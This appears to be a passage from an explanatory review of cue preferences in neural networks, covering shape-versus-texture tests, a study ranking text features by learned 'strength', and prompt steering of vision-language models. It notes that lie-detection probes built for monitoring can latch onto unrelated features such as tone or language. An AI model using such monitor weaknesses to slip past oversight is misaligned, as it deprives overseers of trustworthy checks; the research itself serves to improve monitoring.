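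The researchers conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training can greatly reduce this reliance. The first conclusion has weaker support than the second because the alterations differ in strength. By the paper's measures, a similar texture filter left about 52% of the texture information, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape information. Accuracy would probably fall further under the shuffle even if a network relied equally on shape and texture.

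Colour, which dominates in coloured MNIST, matters little here. This is probably because few ImageNet categories have a distinctive colour, so colour is easy to extract but predicts little. On most of the medical datasets in the same study, removing colour greatly reduced accuracy. Networks relied more on texture when classifying aerial and satellite images than when classifying ordinary photographs. These differences fit the distinction between availability and predictivity, and they count against a single ranking of image cues for all datasets.

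In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) also object to the ratio in the 2019 measure, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Many of the pictures are also hard to read. Agreement between people was 0.73 for the shapes and only 0.29 for the textures, where 1 is perfect agreement.

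Their replacement has 6,000 images that show either a shape or a texture, from categories that people can recognise by that cue alone. A network's score is the reciprocal of the correct category's rank among all its answers, so a rank of 2 gives ½ and a rank of 100 gives 1/100. By this measure, the texture preference of a standard ResNet-50 is 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the 2019 pictures.

The new images contain no conflicts between the two cues, so they test how well a network can use each cue when the other is missing. The lower figure therefore does not show that the cues would have equal influence if they conflicted. The 2019 result still fairly describes how these networks classify pictures covered in a misleading texture, but it is poor evidence of a built-in preference for texture.

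### A strength rating for features of text

A 2026 study of text classifiers measured cue preferences on a much larger scale, using 37 binary features of written passages. Some concern style, such as whether the passage is in Spanish or English, or whether its wording is formal or casual. Others concern content, such as whether the passage makes false claims or gives harmful advice. The rest include code, sentence structure and inserted marks such as a particular emoji.

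For each pair of features, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. Have a language model write passages with all four combinations of the two features, on topics drawn from a shared pool. A second model checks the features of each passage.
2. Train a classifier on two opposite combinations, such as Spanish code against English prose. Either feature then predicts every training label.
3. Test it on the other two combinations, here Spanish prose and English code, where the features disagree.

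They could build 663 pairs and trained on each in both directions of the correlation, which gave 1,326 contests. Most contests used Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. In one version, they fine-tuned all the model's weights to make it answer with the right class letter. In another, they left the model unchanged and trained a linear probe on its activations, averaged over the passage.

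The outcome of a contest is the average log-odds with which the classifier follows the first feature rather than the second on the two test combinations. The researchers found that one number per feature, its *strength*, predicts this outcome well:

outcome for A against B ≈ strength of A − strength of B.

This works like the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. To test it, the researchers left out one pair, estimated the strengths from the rest, and predicted the winner of that pair. They were right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. The preferences were also consistent. When A beat B and B beat C, A beat C in 98.4% of cases for fine-tuning and 99.7% for probes.

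A classifier trained on Spanish code and English prose sorted new passages by language rather than by whether they were code. Language and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits throughout a passage, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest. A classifier trained to separate emotional lies from neutral truths could still sort by emotional tone even when every sentence in a passage was false. A classifier meant to detect lies for monitoring could therefore learn almost any other property that its examples share.

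The stable ranking is the small-image result that carries over most clearly. On a sample of 100 pairs, the probe rankings for four other language models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with the ranking for Qwen3-1.7B. The fine-tuning rankings correlated at 0.82 to 0.92. But the ranking depends on the training method as well as the text, since the correlation between the probe and fine-tuning rankings was only 0.63.

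For probes, a short calculation explains the strengths. Let *a* be the change in the average activations when feature A is present, and *b* the change for feature B, and suppose that the two changes add. The averages of the two training classes then differ by *a* + *b*, and a strongly regularised probe points roughly in that direction. A passage with A but not B lies at (*a* − *b*)/2 from the midpoint, so its score is

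(*a* + *b*) · (*a* − *b*)/2 = (‖*a*‖² − ‖*b*‖²)/2.

The probe therefore follows whichever feature moves the activations further. If the lengths of *a* and *b* are 3 and 1, A wins by 4. The kernel theory explains colour similarly, since the feature whose averages are further apart has the larger eigenvalue. For fine-tuning, the size of the change in activations predicted a feature's strength much less well, and the researchers could not identify what else determines it.

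These contests, like those of Eulig and colleagues, measure only a default preference. In follow-up tests, the researchers added passages in which the features disagreed and the label followed the weaker one. The number of these counterexamples mattered, not their share of the training data. When the researchers added a whole third combination of the features, the classifier handled the fourth correctly in 69% of cases, but this failed systematically when one feature was much stronger than the other. Most of the failures involved behaviours such as lying.

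The researchers think their overall account is about 80% likely to be correct, and that it is more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong. People designed the experiments, but AI systems carried out most of the work, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers worry most about the quality of the generated passages. They checked some alternative explanations and found that passage length and topic predicted the winner no better, or barely better, than chance.

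### Preferences that an instruction can move

An experimenter can tell a language model to ignore a feature, but can't tell the networks in the coloured-digit experiments to ignore colour because they receive only images. In the text study, the researchers repeated the contests with a prompt that described the intended feature and told the model to ignore every other property of the text.

With fine-tuning, naming a feature made the classifier rely on it more in the large majority of conditions, including most of those in which the classifier had favoured another feature. The classifier relied less on some of the strongest features when they were named, perhaps because its reliance on them had little room to increase. In a model with 27 billion parameters, even naming lying as the feature made the classifier rely on it more.

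The same instruction barely affected the probes, although the model read it before the passage. The activations on the passage hardly changed, so the instruction seems to alter how the model uses its representation of the text rather than the representation itself. A developer who trains a probe to detect lying therefore cannot rely on a clearer instruction to correct a shortcut in the training examples.

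Instructions work only up to a point on vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) built seven kinds of image in which different cues point to different objects. One has a different picture in each half, another has a misleading word written over an object, and a third takes its red, green and blue channels from three different photographs. The researchers asked models to name the object, first with a neutral question and then with one worded to favour a particular cue.

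The table gives the ranges across four models. The last column gives the highest accuracy that a linear probe reached on that kind of image at any layer.

| Target cue | Chosen with neutral question | Chosen when the question targets it | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left half | 47–72% | almost 100% | 96–99% |
| Written word | 7–43% | 98–100% | 96–99% |
| Picture in the background | 45–48% | 54–68% | at most 86% |
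| Red channel | 29–33% | 28–33% | at most 49% |

Instructions worked almost perfectly for cues that a probe could decode easily, and poorly for the others. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) had earlier found that prompts could shift preferences between shape and texture to some extent.

Information can be present in a model even when it is hard to decode. Gavrikov and colleagues trained 32 extra input vectors for the image encoder of two models, without changing the models' weights. With these vectors, the models chose the background picture about 97% of the time. The encoder could therefore extract the cue, but a written instruction could not make it do so. The red channel remained hard to target even with the added vectors.

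Examples were much less effective than instructions. Showing the models five images with answers that followed the target cue almost never moved their preference as intended. When the answers followed the written word, the models could describe the rule in 74–100% of cases, but they applied it in only 3–35%.

These models also lack the stable ranking found in the text study. Only three of the seven preferences had the same direction in every model. The share of answers that followed the object instead of the written word rose from 29.4% in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 96.5% in the 27-billion-parameter model. The two studies are hard to compare on this point because the text classifiers learned new labels from ambiguous examples, while the vision-language models used preferences they already had.

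### When the direction of the correlation matters

For some pairs of features in the text study, which feature the model learned depended on which values went together in training, so strength alone does not always decide the outcome. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, it learned mood. When they paired confident with sad and hedged with happy, it learned confidence. Reversing the correlation between sycophancy and hedging also changed which of the two the model learned.

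This happened almost only with fine-tuning. The calculation for probes suggests why, since reversing the correlation replaces *b* with −*b*, which leaves ‖*a*‖² − ‖*b*‖² unchanged. Most of the affected pairs were features whose activations overlapped, such as mood and confidence. However, many overlapping pairs were unaffected, and the researchers found no rule that separates the two groups.

The coloured-digit experiments give little reason to expect this complication. Pairing red with 3 and green with 7 should be much the same task as the opposite pairing, since neither colour resembles either digit. Features of text often have related meanings, so one pairing can fit better than the other with what a pretrained model has already learned. A single strength per feature is therefore only an approximation for a fine-tuned model. To find out which feature a classifier will learn, a developer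 has to test the pairing that occurs in the training data.
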